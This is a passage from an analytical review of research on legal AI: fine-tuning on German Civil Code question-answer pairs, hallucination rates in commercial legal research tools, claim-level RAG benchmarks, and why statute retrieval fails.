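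The zero for Level 4 is suspicious because the published reviewer prompt takes a single clause of the Civil Code, so it could not have checked an answer drawn from three sections. Either the team used another prompt or it accepted these pairs with little or no review. Level 4 pairs make up less than 2% of the training set, so the models had little practice at combining provisions.

The printed examples also suggest that the reviewer did not strictly enforce the rule about using only the supplied text. § 857 is one short sentence with nothing about timing. Yet the answer to the sole heir promises legal possession "immediately", and the answer about the locked flat makes the heir possessor from the moment of inheritance. Both statements are legally correct, and the code does address timing in § 1922, reproduced on the statute site lexmea, under which the estate passes to the heirs on death.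 But the reviewer was instructed to reject any answer with information not stated in the clause. GPT-4's training probably supplied the timing when it wrote the answers, which made GPT-4 a poor choice to check them for outside information. The first answer is also weak because the heir asked about access to the belongings and the reply is about legal possession, which does not guarantee physical access.

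The Level 4 example goes further beyond its text. A couple has separated and one of them has filed for divorce. A creditor of one spouse seizes goods in the other's flat, and then the debtor dies. The question asks which provisions govern the heir's possession, the presumption about who owns the seized goods, and the date for calculating accrued gains (the growth in each spouse's wealth during the marriage, which the law equalises when the marriage ends). The answer lists § 857, § 1362 and § 1384. These are three separate lookups, with very little reasoning connecting them. Under § 1362 the goods are presumed to belong to the debtor, except when the spouses live apart and the goods are with the other spouse. The exception fits these facts, but the answer recites it and the rule without applying either.

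The citation of § 1384 is worse, because this marriage ended in death, and the headings in *Untertitel 1*, the code's subtitle on statutory marital property, assign § 1384 to divorce and § 1371 to death. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1987 that § 1384 applies by analogy if a spouse dies after a divorce petition and the conditions for divorce were met, according to the headnote reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe. So the date in the answer is probably right, but it depends on case law that was not in the prompt, and the answer leaves out the court's condition. A model trained on this pair learns that § 1384 covers death during divorce proceedings, which is not in the section's text.

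### What happened to the scores

Bashir and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on each set with identical settings. They tested the models on held-out sections of the Civil Code, with 715 open and 1,845 multiple-choice questions in separate tests. Two more tests, with 732 open and 1,315 multiple-choice questions, came from LegalMC4, a collection of court decisions, legal opinions and other legal documents crawled from the web. GPT-4.1 graded the open answers. All scores are percentages.

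| Model and training | Civil Code, open | Civil Code, multiple choice | LegalMC4, open | LegalMC4, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 39.2 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama, simple pairs | 37.6 | 64.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama, graded pairs | 59.2 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 36.8 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, simple pairs | 46.6 | 67.1 | 41.8 | 66.9 |
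| Gemma, graded pairs | 76.4 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 72.0 |

The graded pairs helped both models on every test. Gemma beat GPT-5 on open Civil Code questions by 1.7 points, or about 12 questions, which could easily be chance. On open LegalMC4 questions, GPT-5 led Gemma by nearly 23 points, and GPT-5-mini led it by almost 16. Both OpenAI models ran with minimal reasoning to make the comparison with non-reasoning models fairer, so these are not their best scores.

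The simple pairs did little for multiple-choice accuracy and lowered Llama's score on open LegalMC4 questions by 7.6 points. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to a lack of quality control. Pairs like the one on inheritability may also have taught Llama to reply with a section number from memory instead of using the answer in the passage it had just received. The harm was not general, since the same pairs raised Gemma's score on open Civil Code questions by 9.8 points.

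The experiment doesn't show what made the graded set better. That set has more varied questions, it went through a reviewer, and it is 52% larger, which at seven passes through the data also means 52% more training. Filtering the simple pairs, or training on the graded ones unfiltered, would have separated the effects of at least two of these differences. The team left the simple set unfiltered to keep it a minimal baseline, which is reasonable for showing that the whole pipeline works but gives little guidance on which parts to copy. The printed prompt for the simple set also omits the Civil Code, though it lists the other three bodies of law. The § 857 example suggests that this is a slip, but if it reflects a real difference in coverage, the comparison on Civil Code questions is unfair.

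Fine-tuning did little harm to general ability. Gemma gained two to three points on ARC, a test of school science questions, and on its German translation, but slipped from 71.6% to 71.0% on the broader MMLU. Llama lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 1.7 on the German version of ARC, and its other scores changed less. These losses are smaller than those Kujanpää and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, possibly because the German team used a low learning rate, a twentieth of the one in the Ontario experiment. But all these tests are multiple choice, so they would not show whether a model had started to invent citations when writing freely or had stopped flagging questions it could not answer.

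### What improved, if not memory of the articles

Splitting the data by section is a strict precaution. If the team had split by question, the question about the locked flat could have put § 857 in the training data while the one about the brother's belongings put it in the test, and the score would have reflected recall as well as learning. A Vietnamese project, Ngo and Nguyen's *MinLegal at VLSP2025-LegalSLM*, shows how looser practice can inflate scores. Its last stage of training included a competition's public test questions. The model averaged 85.2% on those and 79.5% on the private ones, though the private questions may also have been harder.

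Because of this precaution, the study never measures how well the model answers new questions about the sections it trained on, which is what a developer who trains on the Civil Code wants to know. The scores therefore don't estimate how much law the pairs put into the weights. Several other things could have raised them.

One possible explanation is that the base models had already learned much of the code and fine-tuning helped them use it. That would fit Gekhman and colleagues' general conclusion about fine-tuning, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the Surface Alignment Hypothesis. Both models' training data must have included a good deal of the Civil Code from the web. But in *GPBam*'s recitation test, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 7.4 out of 100 on the provisions most relevant to public law exams, the lowest of 32 models, and 10.2 on those that German courts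 cite most. (Gemma 3 12B was not tested.) A model may be able to answer that heirs take possession without being able to quote § 857, so Llama may still have learned some of the rules, but it is much less likely to have learned which sections contain them.

The models may also have learned what a good answer looks like. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) found in *From Style to Facts* that style is much easier to teach than facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 to 700 chatbot exchanges in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model then matched answers to tones with 96% accuracy. When they trained the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its knowledge cutoff, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Part of that gap was due to format, because question-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did. For the German models, the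 style to learn would be a short, lawyerly reply in German that answers the question directly and names a section.

Several patterns in the German scores fit this explanation. Before training, Gemma scored higher than Llama on both multiple-choice tests but lower on both open ones. This would be surprising if the open scores measured only knowledge of law and skill at reading it. The judge may have tended to mark down the form of Gemma's answers before training. If so, some of the 39.6-point gain came only from a change in form.

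The multiple-choice results also suggest a smaller gain in knowledge. On Civil Code questions, training removed 63% of Gemma's errors in open answers but only 25% of its multiple-choice errors. For Llama, the figures were 33% and 12%. Lucky guesses do not distort this comparison, because with a fixed number of options they reduce the error rate by the same factor before and after training. Producing a rule is harder than recognising it, so training might have improved recall in ways a multiple-choice test would not measure. Still, Gemma's multiple-choice gain of 8.1 points seems a better guide to how much more law it could use, and is respectable for sections it had not trained on.

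GPT-5-mini's scores are another hint that training taught Llama 3.1 8B the expected style of answer. In the *GPBam* recitation test, GPT-5-mini scored 21.7 and 17.4 on the two sets of provisions, well above Llama on both. Yet the trained Llama came within 3.5 points of it on open Civil Code questions. Unless the questions came with the statute, Llama nearly matched a model that knew the code much better, and having learned the expected style would help to explain that. Showing the untrained models a handful of graded pairs in the prompt would have been a simple way to test this. If they had then scored 60% or 70%, the training would have taught mainly style.

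Some law may have carried over too. Splitting the data by section keeps the text of a tested provision out of training, but rules in a code overlap and refer to one another. A pair about § 1384 could help with a test question on § 1371, because both concern the calculation of accrued gains. It is unclear how far this extends. One discouraging sign is that SteuerLLM, a 28-billion-parameter model adapted to German tax law, came 25th of the 32 models on *GPBam*'s public law exams, behind three of four general models of similar size. However, those exams are much harder than questions on a single section, and the ranking does not show whether SteuerLLM had improved on the model it was adapted from.

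### Whether the models could see the statute

These results would have to be interpreted differently if the test prompts included the relevant section of the Civil Code, and Bashir and colleagues don't state whether they did. They print a LegalMC4 question with its passage, but no test question on the Civil Code. They describe the Civil Code questions as "grounded in held-out BGB sections", which could mean that the prompts included those sections or only that the questions were based on them.

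The training was almost certainly closed-book, since there would be no point in banning section numbers from client-style questions if the prompt included the provision. A test in the same form would also be closed-book, but the scores don't confirm that it was. The model's 36.8% seems too low if it was given the relevant section, yet it scored only 38.7% on open LegalMC4 questions, where it definitely had the passage.

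If the statute was supplied, the models became better at using a text, much like the Canadian model trained with the act in its prompt, and the result doesn't show whether they remembered the law. If it was not supplied, they answered from what they had learned before training on the German pairs, with better form and perhaps some help from related sections. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that pairs written from an article can replace the article.

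### Grades without a citation check

The scores on the open questions measure factual correctness, with no separate score for the citation. An answer that states the right rule but cites the wrong section might therefore pass, although it would be misgrounded as a legal answer. The multiple-choice tests don't measure citation accuracy either, because the model only has to choose an option.

The models are likely to have trouble with citations because every training answer names a section, which taught them always to name one. For a held-out section, the number could only come from the original training or from a prompt that contained it. Zhao and colleagues found that numerical facts are harder to instil by fine-tuning than categorical ones, and a section number has almost no meaning to help a model remember it. The German pairs include a citation whether or not the student knows it, and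 the prompts contain no instruction to write answers that decline. *Stick to What You Know* tests the opposite policy, which also made models better at refusing questions they could not answer.

The Ontario experiment did check citations, and the closed-book fine-tuned model got most of them wrong. Asaria and colleagues also set aside 330 questions on sections that their training pairs did not cover, the closest parallel to the German split. They report a score on these questions only for a model that also had retrieval, which scored 0.31. Neither project tested closed-book citation of unseen sections.

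GPT-4.1 graded models trained on GPT-4's prose, which is only a modest concern. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models trained on the output of related models. The team fine-tuned small models on answers from different large ones, then had the large models or related ones compare the results in pairs. The bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge had also written the training answers, and 8.9% when judge and writer were different models in the same series, which is closest to the German case. Around a win rate of 50%, a score of 8.9% means that a related judge gives a model a win rate about nine points higher than an unrelated judge does. The bias was largest for the smallest fine-tuned models and shrank when the team rewrote answers to remove their style or formatting.

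Choosing the better of two answers depends more on taste than checking facts does, and mathematical questions showed the least bias. More importantly, GPT-4 wrote both German training sets, so bias towards its prose should also have raised scores after training on the simple pairs, but Llama's open scores fell. Preference for a related model's style might explain a few of Gemma's 39.6 points, but not most of them. A larger weakness is that Bashir and colleagues report no check by lawyers of either the grades or the training pairs. They rely on earlier work in which similar automatic grading agreed well with experts.

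### Noisy passages as a stand-in for retrieval

The study has no RAG baseline. Bashir and colleagues argue that LegalMC4 partly fills this gap, because its documents contain formatting errors, digressions and irrelevant passages, much like the results of a real search. A model that answers well from them should also work well as the part of a RAG system that writes the answer.

The gains of 12.4 points for Llama and 15.8 for Gemma on open questions support one step of this argument. They are evidence that closed-book training did not stop the models from using a supplied text, and probably made them better at it. The scores could easily have fallen instead, as Llama's did after training on the simple pairs.

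But LegalMC4 does not include the search itself. Each question comes from the passage supplied with it, so the passage always contains the answer, and the only noise in this supplied-text setting is the rest of that document. Results from a search of the Civil Code are harder to handle because they include neighbouring sections that look just as authoritative as the right one, and sometimes the right one is missing. LegalMC4 does not test whether a model can choose between competing provisions or abstain when the governing one is missing, which were the steps that failed in Ontario.

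The passage in the printed example describes a rule from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that stopped landlords from ending a lease solely over rent unpaid between April and June 2020. The question is what rules apply to ending a lease during the pandemic, and it gives no date. The expected answer repeats the passage, so a model that does the same would earn full credit even if the rule had since changed or a later provision had extended it. The test measures grounding in the computer science sense, but a legal assistant also needs the document that applies to the date of the facts.

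The questions themselves may be flawed. GPT-5 scored only 72.0% on the multiple-choice version with the passage available, barely more than GPT-5-mini or the trained Gemma. Minimal reasoning may partly explain this, but such closely bunched scores are often a sign of ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. The models differed more on the open version, where the trained Gemma scored far below both OpenAI models. For a team that already has a working search and is free to send its documents to an outside provider, these results favour a stronger general model over a fine-tuned small one.

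A rough calculation shows what a RAG baseline would have had to achieve. Suppose that the Civil Code test was closed-book, so that *m* is 0.764, and take the untrained Gemma's 0.368 as c₀, its accuracy when search fails. If the untrained model were right 90% of the time with the governing section in its prompt, an invented figure, the threshold would be

(0.764 − 0.368) / (0.90 − 0.368) ≈ 0.74.

Search would need to find the section about three times in four. The searches Prior and colleagues ran on the same code fell well short of that, which suggests the fine-tuned model could do better. But their questions often needed several sections, while each question here came from a single section and is probably much easier to search for. And if the untrained Gemma lost marks for the form of its answers, 0.368 understates what it knew. A few examples in the prompt would then lower the threshold,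 for instance to 0.61 if c₀ were 0.55.

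## Retrieval systems that cite real law and still get it wrong: American research tools, the GDPR and the Luxembourg civil code

A RAG system can cite only real law and still give wrong answers. American lawyers were already paying for such systems in early 2024, before anyone had published a systematic test of them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Researchers from Stanford and Yale then asked the two companies' products 202 questions. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, reports that the products gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of them.

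### Three research tools and 202 questions

Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases, statutes and regulations. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, comes from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, and searches only the practice guides that the company's lawyers write.

The team registered its questions in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or the date, for instance because a court had overruled a case. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand. When a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades, the grades matched 85% of the time.

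An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support one of its key claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The rest counted as accurate. The results, as percentages of questions, were as follows.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
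| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). So retrieval probably helped, although the products may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate in the last column only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 45% for the other two tools.

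Westlaw's error rate partly reflects the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement failed an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates don't estimate how often lawyers met errors in daily use. The rates are still high enough to refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated such errors.

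### Real sources behind wrong answers

One of the wrong answers concerned the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. Section 2680(h) of title 28 of the US Code allows claims for certain intentional wrongs, such as assault, by federal law enforcement officers. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the section allows these claims only when the officers are acting in their capacity to search, seize evidence or make arrests, and cited a Practical Law guide to the Act's exceptions.

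According to that guide, the officer need not be doing any of those things. The guide cites *Millbrook v. United States*, the 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court settled the point. So the answer is misgrounded, even though its source exists, is on the right topic and states the correct rule. A lawyer who trusted the answer might turn away a prisoner with a claim for assault by a guard, the kind of claim Millbrook brought.

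In that case the search had apparently worked and the model misread the result. A model can also read its source accurately and still be wrong. Lexis+ AI answered that a new Missouri statute made it a misdemeanor to sleep or camp on state-owned land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. In *Byrd*, Missouri's Supreme Court struck down the bill containing that statute. The court had to describe the statute before striking it down, so a chunk from that part of the decision would fully support the answer. The answer could therefore be grounded in the computer science sense, even though a client who followed it would be obeying a void law.

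Ask Practical Law AI also left out a condition of a rule of evidence. Under Rule 804(b)(2), federal courts can admit a dying person's statement about the cause of death only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. According to the tool's answer, the rule is commonly used in homicide cases but could in theory apply to any case. The citation was right, so a reader who knew the rule only vaguely would have had little reason to check the answer.

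Westlaw's tool made many of its answers harder to check by stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag in Westlaw's system for marking bad law. If so, a system meant to warn lawyers about overruled cases hid the fact that an answer relied on one.

The products also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. These shares are approximate, because a hallucination could have several causes and the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model. They still suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than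 Westlaw.

### The vendors' replies and the newer products

Part of the dispute was about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis later explained that it was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The *Byrd* answer meets that standard because its link leads to a real case. The researchers point out that a tool could also meet it by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

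Thomson Reuters refused the team access to AI-Assisted Research three times. The first results covered Ask Practical Law AI instead, and the company granted access only after they came out. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts that the company also said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, and quotes a critic who complains that the vendors answered with unpublished data.

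The 2024 rates probably no longer hold, because the current products are built on much better models. LexisNexis released a successor, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. According to LLRX's review of the research, newer generations of models tend to hallucinate less.

This type of error still occurs, though. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The authorities cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer. One case doesn't show how often such errors happen, and a careful lawyer would have caught these. But CoCounsel's original developer, before Thomson Reuters bought it, had advertised that the tool did not make up facts.

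### Separating the search from the answer

Developers learn little about what to repair when answers are graded only as a whole. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) splits answers into claims, or single factual statements, and traces each one to the retrieved text or the reference answer. Its benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 149 questions in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and the questions, which imitate those of citizens, officials and lawyers. A legal expert reviewed both. Only three questions depend on the jurisdiction or the date, so the benchmark hardly tests for outdated law.

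Das and colleagues cut each law into overlapping chunks of 600 tokens and gave the model the ten best. They paired two searches, BM25 and a dense search called E5-Mistral, with four models that wrote the answers. Three of their measures matter most here:

- Claim recall = reference claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ all reference claims
- Faithfulness = answer claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ all answer claims
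- Precision = answer claims that the reference answer supports ÷ all answer claims

Claim recall measures only the search. Faithfulness measures whether the model kept to the retrieved text, whether or not that text is correct. Precision compares the answer with the reference and ignores the retrieved text. Das and colleagues also count hallucinated claims, which neither the reference nor the retrieved text supports. Each cell below gives the English percentage first, then the French.

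| Search and model | Claim recall | Faithfulness | Precision | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 / 65.1 | 93.3 / 76.1 | 45.0 / 43.6 | 4.6 / 17.9 |
| BM25, Mixtral-8x7B | 82.7 / 64.7 | 93.1 / 79.5 | 49.1 / 48.2 | 3.4 / 16.4 |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 82.2 / 90.5 | 92.4 / 93.9 | 54.3 / 65.6 | 2.9 / 4.1 |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 86.1 / 90.8 | 90.9 / 98.1 | 49.6 / 66.4 | 1.5 / 1.2 |
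| E5, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 / 80.0 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 47.8 / 52.6 | 9.5 / 11.2 |
| E5, Mixtral-8x7B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 91.9 / 94.2 | 49.0 / 64.5 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| E5, GPT-4o | 65.4 / 80.3 | 89.1 / 94.0 | 59.8 / 69.7 | 3.0 / 3.3 |
| E5, GPT-5 | 65.4 / 79.3 | 85.7 / 91.4 | 59.5 / 64.5 | 5.6 / 4.9 |

On the GDPR, BM25 clearly beat the dense search. Das and colleagues suggest that matching exact words, as BM25 does, suits legal terminology, which seems plausible for a law that uses its defined terms consistently.

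The French results for BM25 are odd because claim recall is about 65% with Llama and Mixtral but over 90% with the two GPT models. The model that writes the answer cannot change what the search has already returned, so something else must have differed between these runs. The two runs with low recall also have the highest hallucination rates in the table, 17.9% and 16.4%. With the dense search, Mixtral's rate in French fell to 4.7%, so it would be a mistake to blame the bad results on the French language or on these models alone.

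More generally, answers usually contained fewer hallucinated claims when the search had higher claim recall. This was true in seven of the table's eight comparisons in which the same model answered the same questions with each search. The exception is GPT-4o in French, where the difference is under one point.

The measures also separate claims the search missed from claims the model left out. On the GDPR, BM25 missed about 14% of the reference claims, and GPT-5 left out about 13% of those it received. With dense search, the figures were 35% and 19%. A developer using dense search would therefore gain more from improving the search first, while one using BM25 would gain about as much from getting the model to use more of what it receives as from improving the search.

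### Faithful to the text but not to the reference

Most of the English answers were over 90% faithful, but precision was below 50% in five of the eight English runs. Both can be true because the two measures compare the answer with different texts.

Suppose someone asks how soon a company must report a data breach to the regulator. The reference answer makes two claims from Article 33 of the GDPR: the company must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and it need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The assistant gives both and adds that a late report must include reasons for the delay, that a processor (a firm handling data on the company's behalf) must alert the company without undue delay, and that the company must document every breach. Many readers would prefer the assistant's answer, but it is only 40% precise because just two of its five claims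 are in the reference. It is 100% faithful because all five are in Article 33.

Now suppose the assistant adds that no report is necessary if the data were encrypted. Article 34's exemption for encrypted data covers informing the people affected, not the regulator. A checker that overlooks the difference would still score the answer as 100% faithful. Precision falls to 33%, but the dangerous addition lowers it no more than another harmless one would. Neither score shows that the answer has become much worse.

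The published figures suggest that most of the low precision comes from additions of the harmless kind. Of every 100 claims that GPT-5 made about the GDPR with BM25, about 50 were in the reference answer. Another 49 were not in the reference, but the checker found support for them in the retrieved text. Only 1.5 had support in neither. (These figures imply a faithfulness of about 97%. The 90.9% in the table looks like a misprint, because in every other row the components add up to within half a point.)

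Better search also lowered precision. GPT-5's precision on the GDPR was 59.5% with dense search and 49.6% with BM25, although BM25 found more of the relevant law and led to fewer hallucinated claims. GPT-4o and Llama show the same pattern in English, while Mixtral's precision hardly changed. This suggests that models given more relevant law say more of it, and that low precision probably doesn't mostly reflect legal error.

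Das and colleagues conclude instead that the models tend to misinterpret or overgeneralise relevant passages. But by their own definition, the retrieved text supports these 49 claims, so they can be misinterpretations only if the checker made a mistake. They also rank dense search with GPT-4o as the best system because of its precision, arguing that false legal information does more harm than an omission. That principle is right, but precision here is a poor measure of false information. BM25 with GPT-5 had the fewest unsupported claims in both languages and also covered the most of the reference answers.

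The checker made mistakes, so not all 49 claims were true to the text. On the GDPR, the legal expert judged that about 15% of the claims it marked as supported were not. At that rate, about seven of the 49 would be unsupported and about 42 supported. This correction is rough, because the checker's error rate may be different for claims outside the reference. Some of the 42 could still be misgrounded in the legal sense, because they accurately report an article that does not govern the question. A lawyer would have to read the extra claims one by one to find those.

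### How far to trust an automatic checker

All these scores depend on RefChecker, a program that used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to extract claims and compare them with a text. To test it, Das and colleagues had it extract 968 claims from 152 answers, which the legal expert reviewed. The paper reports that 838 of the 968 claims (87%) were valid, but it also gives a figure of about 98%, based on a smaller total.

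The expert also labelled each valid claim as supported by the legal context, contradicted by it, or neither. RefChecker agreed with the expert on about 72% of the GDPR claims and 75% of the civil code claims. This is good enough to detect large differences between systems, but a gap of two or three points in precision is little evidence of a real difference.

RefChecker did worst on contradictions. The expert found seven claims that contradicted the GDPR, and RefChecker caught one of them while raising about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24 contradictions and raised about 25 false alarms. A lawyer would want such a program to find errors like the answer on § 2680(h), which states the opposite of its source.

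The expert judged that the context supported only 65% of the GDPR claims and 74% of the French ones, which is hard to reconcile with faithfulness scores above 90%. The claims may have come from weaker answers, or the expert may have compared them with less text than the ten chunks. If neither is true, the faithfulness scores are too high.

Newer models do much better when they check claims against a complete document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, took 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and had a language model write 3,396 short claims about them. A quarter were true to the decision. Half contradicted it, for instance by reversing the outcome or attributing the dissent's view to the majority. The remaining quarter added something plausible that the decision did not contain, such as a precedent or the length of a criminal sentence. Seven models then checked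 the claims one at a time, each against the full decision.

The best of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It had extracted the example claims from real briefs and may have written the synthetic ones, which could have given it an advantage. On average, the models accepted only 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the unaddressed claims. Invented precedents were the hardest to spot.

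Demir and Canbaz got much better results on contradictions than RefChecker did, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Their contradictions came from deliberate changes to true claims, whereas RefChecker was tested on mistakes that a model had made on its own. Demir and Canbaz also used newer models. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

Some of the accepted claims were not really false. One decision cited only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim described the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury, which is what that section covers. Most models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz counted this as an error because the decision does not contain those words. Under a strict rule about sources, it is an error. But a lawyer would probably be content with the description, and filling gaps from memory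 becomes dangerous only when the memory is wrong or out of date.

Such a checker would still be useful. Suppose that sources support 90 of every 100 claims an assistant makes. At the average rates for the seven models, a check would pass 88 of the supported claims and between one and two of the ten unsupported ones, so the unsupported share would fall from 10% of all claims to under 2% of those that pass. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The check would also miss a claim that accurately reports the wrong law, because it compares each claim only with the document the assistant cited.

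### What makes statutes hard to search

De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that retrieval has changed the typical error in legal AI from inventing sources to misusing real ones. The paper attributes this to the search, which looks for text that resembles the question, while a lawyer needs the text that governs it. The paper reports no experiment, and the results for Westlaw suggest that models also cause many errors themselves. But its examples explain several failures that a better similarity score would not fix.

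One example comes from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. Item VI(b) is a phrase naming religious entities and temples, along with their charitable organisations. It contains no verb and no rule. The article's opening words identify the governments it binds, and item VI bars them from levying taxes. If someone asks whether religious organisations pay tax in Brazil, a search could easily return item VI(b) alone, since it has the most words in common with the question. The model would then have to supply the rule from memory.

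A program can fix this simply by storing which item belongs to which article and always adding the article's opening words, much as Prior and colleagues searched small chunks of the German code but supplied whole sections. De Martim would also have the program return every item under a provision when the question requires all of them. A search that keeps the ten best chunks cannot guarantee that. If a statute has twelve exceptions, two will be missing, and nothing in the prompt will show that they are.

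Definitions and exclusions in distant articles, like the Ontario Act's rule on shared kitchens, cause more trouble because no chunk size will put them in the same chunk as the main rule. If someone loses a phone with friends' numbers on it and asks whether to report a data breach, the search will find the 72-hour rule in Article 33 but probably not Article 2(2)(c), under which the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. A program could attach the articles on scope and definitions to every prompt about the GDPR. This would add little text for one law but would quickly fill the prompt if the search covered hundreds.

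De Martim also discusses successive versions of one provision. These often differ by only a few words, so a similarity search has little basis for choosing the version for the right date. Researchers can measure this problem using German statutes that have changed.

Retrieval systems also confuse documents with nearly identical wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document, which they call document-level retrieval mismatch. In a pool of 362 documents, this share exceeded 95% for questions about non-disclosure agreements, which mostly repeat the same clauses with different names and dates.

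One question was whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The relevant clause does not contain the company's name, because contracts usually name the parties once and then use labels such as "the Recipient". Once a program has cut the contract into chunks, nothing in the clause connects it to Evelozcity. The search returned the heading of another company's agreement.

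Reuter and colleagues had a small language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, then put the summary at the start of every chunk from that document. The summary of the Evelozcity agreement named the company and the purpose of the contract, and the search then returned the right clause. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch, but the search still found only 42% of the relevant text on average.

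Two legal experts helped design more detailed summaries covering the parties, duration, exclusions and governing law, but these did no better overall than the ordinary ones. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which was useless. Reuter and colleagues suspect that a dense summary can obscure the chunk's content when both share a single embedding. Doubling the length of the ordinary summaries also lowered recall, from 41.8% to 37.8%.

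They did not test statutes, but much the same problem should arise wherever legislatures copy from one another. Neighbouring jurisdictions often have tenancy or privacy acts with similar clauses, and a section on notice rarely repeats the name of the country. Statutes should be easier to fix than contracts, because a program can add the official title, jurisdiction and chapter heading to each chunk without a model-written summary. If the user names the jurisdiction, the program can exclude all the others. But people often ask because they don't know which act applies, and then this doesn't help.

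### When better search did not bring better answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a RAG system for 947 laws, standards and other policy documents on AI. They trained its search component further on questions about these documents, with examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. The best version raised mean reciprocal rank, a common measure that depends on how high the first relevant passage appears, from the original system's 0.64 to 0.75.

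Retraining the search did not improve the answers. On 300 questions drawn from expert commentary, the same model's accuracy was 0.605 with the original search, 0.580 with the retrained one and 0.581 with no search. These differences are small enough to be chance.

The search may not have improved in the way that mattered, though the title suggests that good search can fail to help. The system gave the model the 20 top-ranked passages, and retraining lowered the share of all relevant passages in those 20 from 59% to between 48% and 51%, depending on the version. A model that reads all 20 gains little from having the first relevant passage slightly higher on the list, and it loses any relevant passage that falls outside the 20. If so, the result fits the simple model of RAG in which accuracy depends on the probability *r* that the search finds the governing text.

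This explanation isn't certain either. The search test had only 50 questions, and the team looked for relevant passages only among the top 50 results of the original search, so the retrained version got no credit for relevant passages that only it could find. Mathur and colleagues recognise that the fall in recall may be partly an artefact. At a minimum, developers should measure recall at the number of passages the model will receive.

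The choice of model mattered far more than the search. The system used Mistral-7B, a small open model, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without search. GPT-5.4 may have seen the commentary behind the questions, or at least the policies, during its training. Its accuracy from memory, *m* in the earlier formula, exceeded the small model's accuracy with this search. This comparison is little guide to how GPT-5.4 would have scored with the same passages in its prompt.

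When Mathur and colleagues examined individual errors, they found that a question about one country's AI policy sometimes retrieved another's, because countries borrow each other's language. The model then attributed the foreign rule to the country in the question. This is the same problem as with contracts, but here each passage was already labeled with the document's name and issuing authority. Such labels evidently reduce the confusion but don't eliminate it, at least when the search isn't required to use them.

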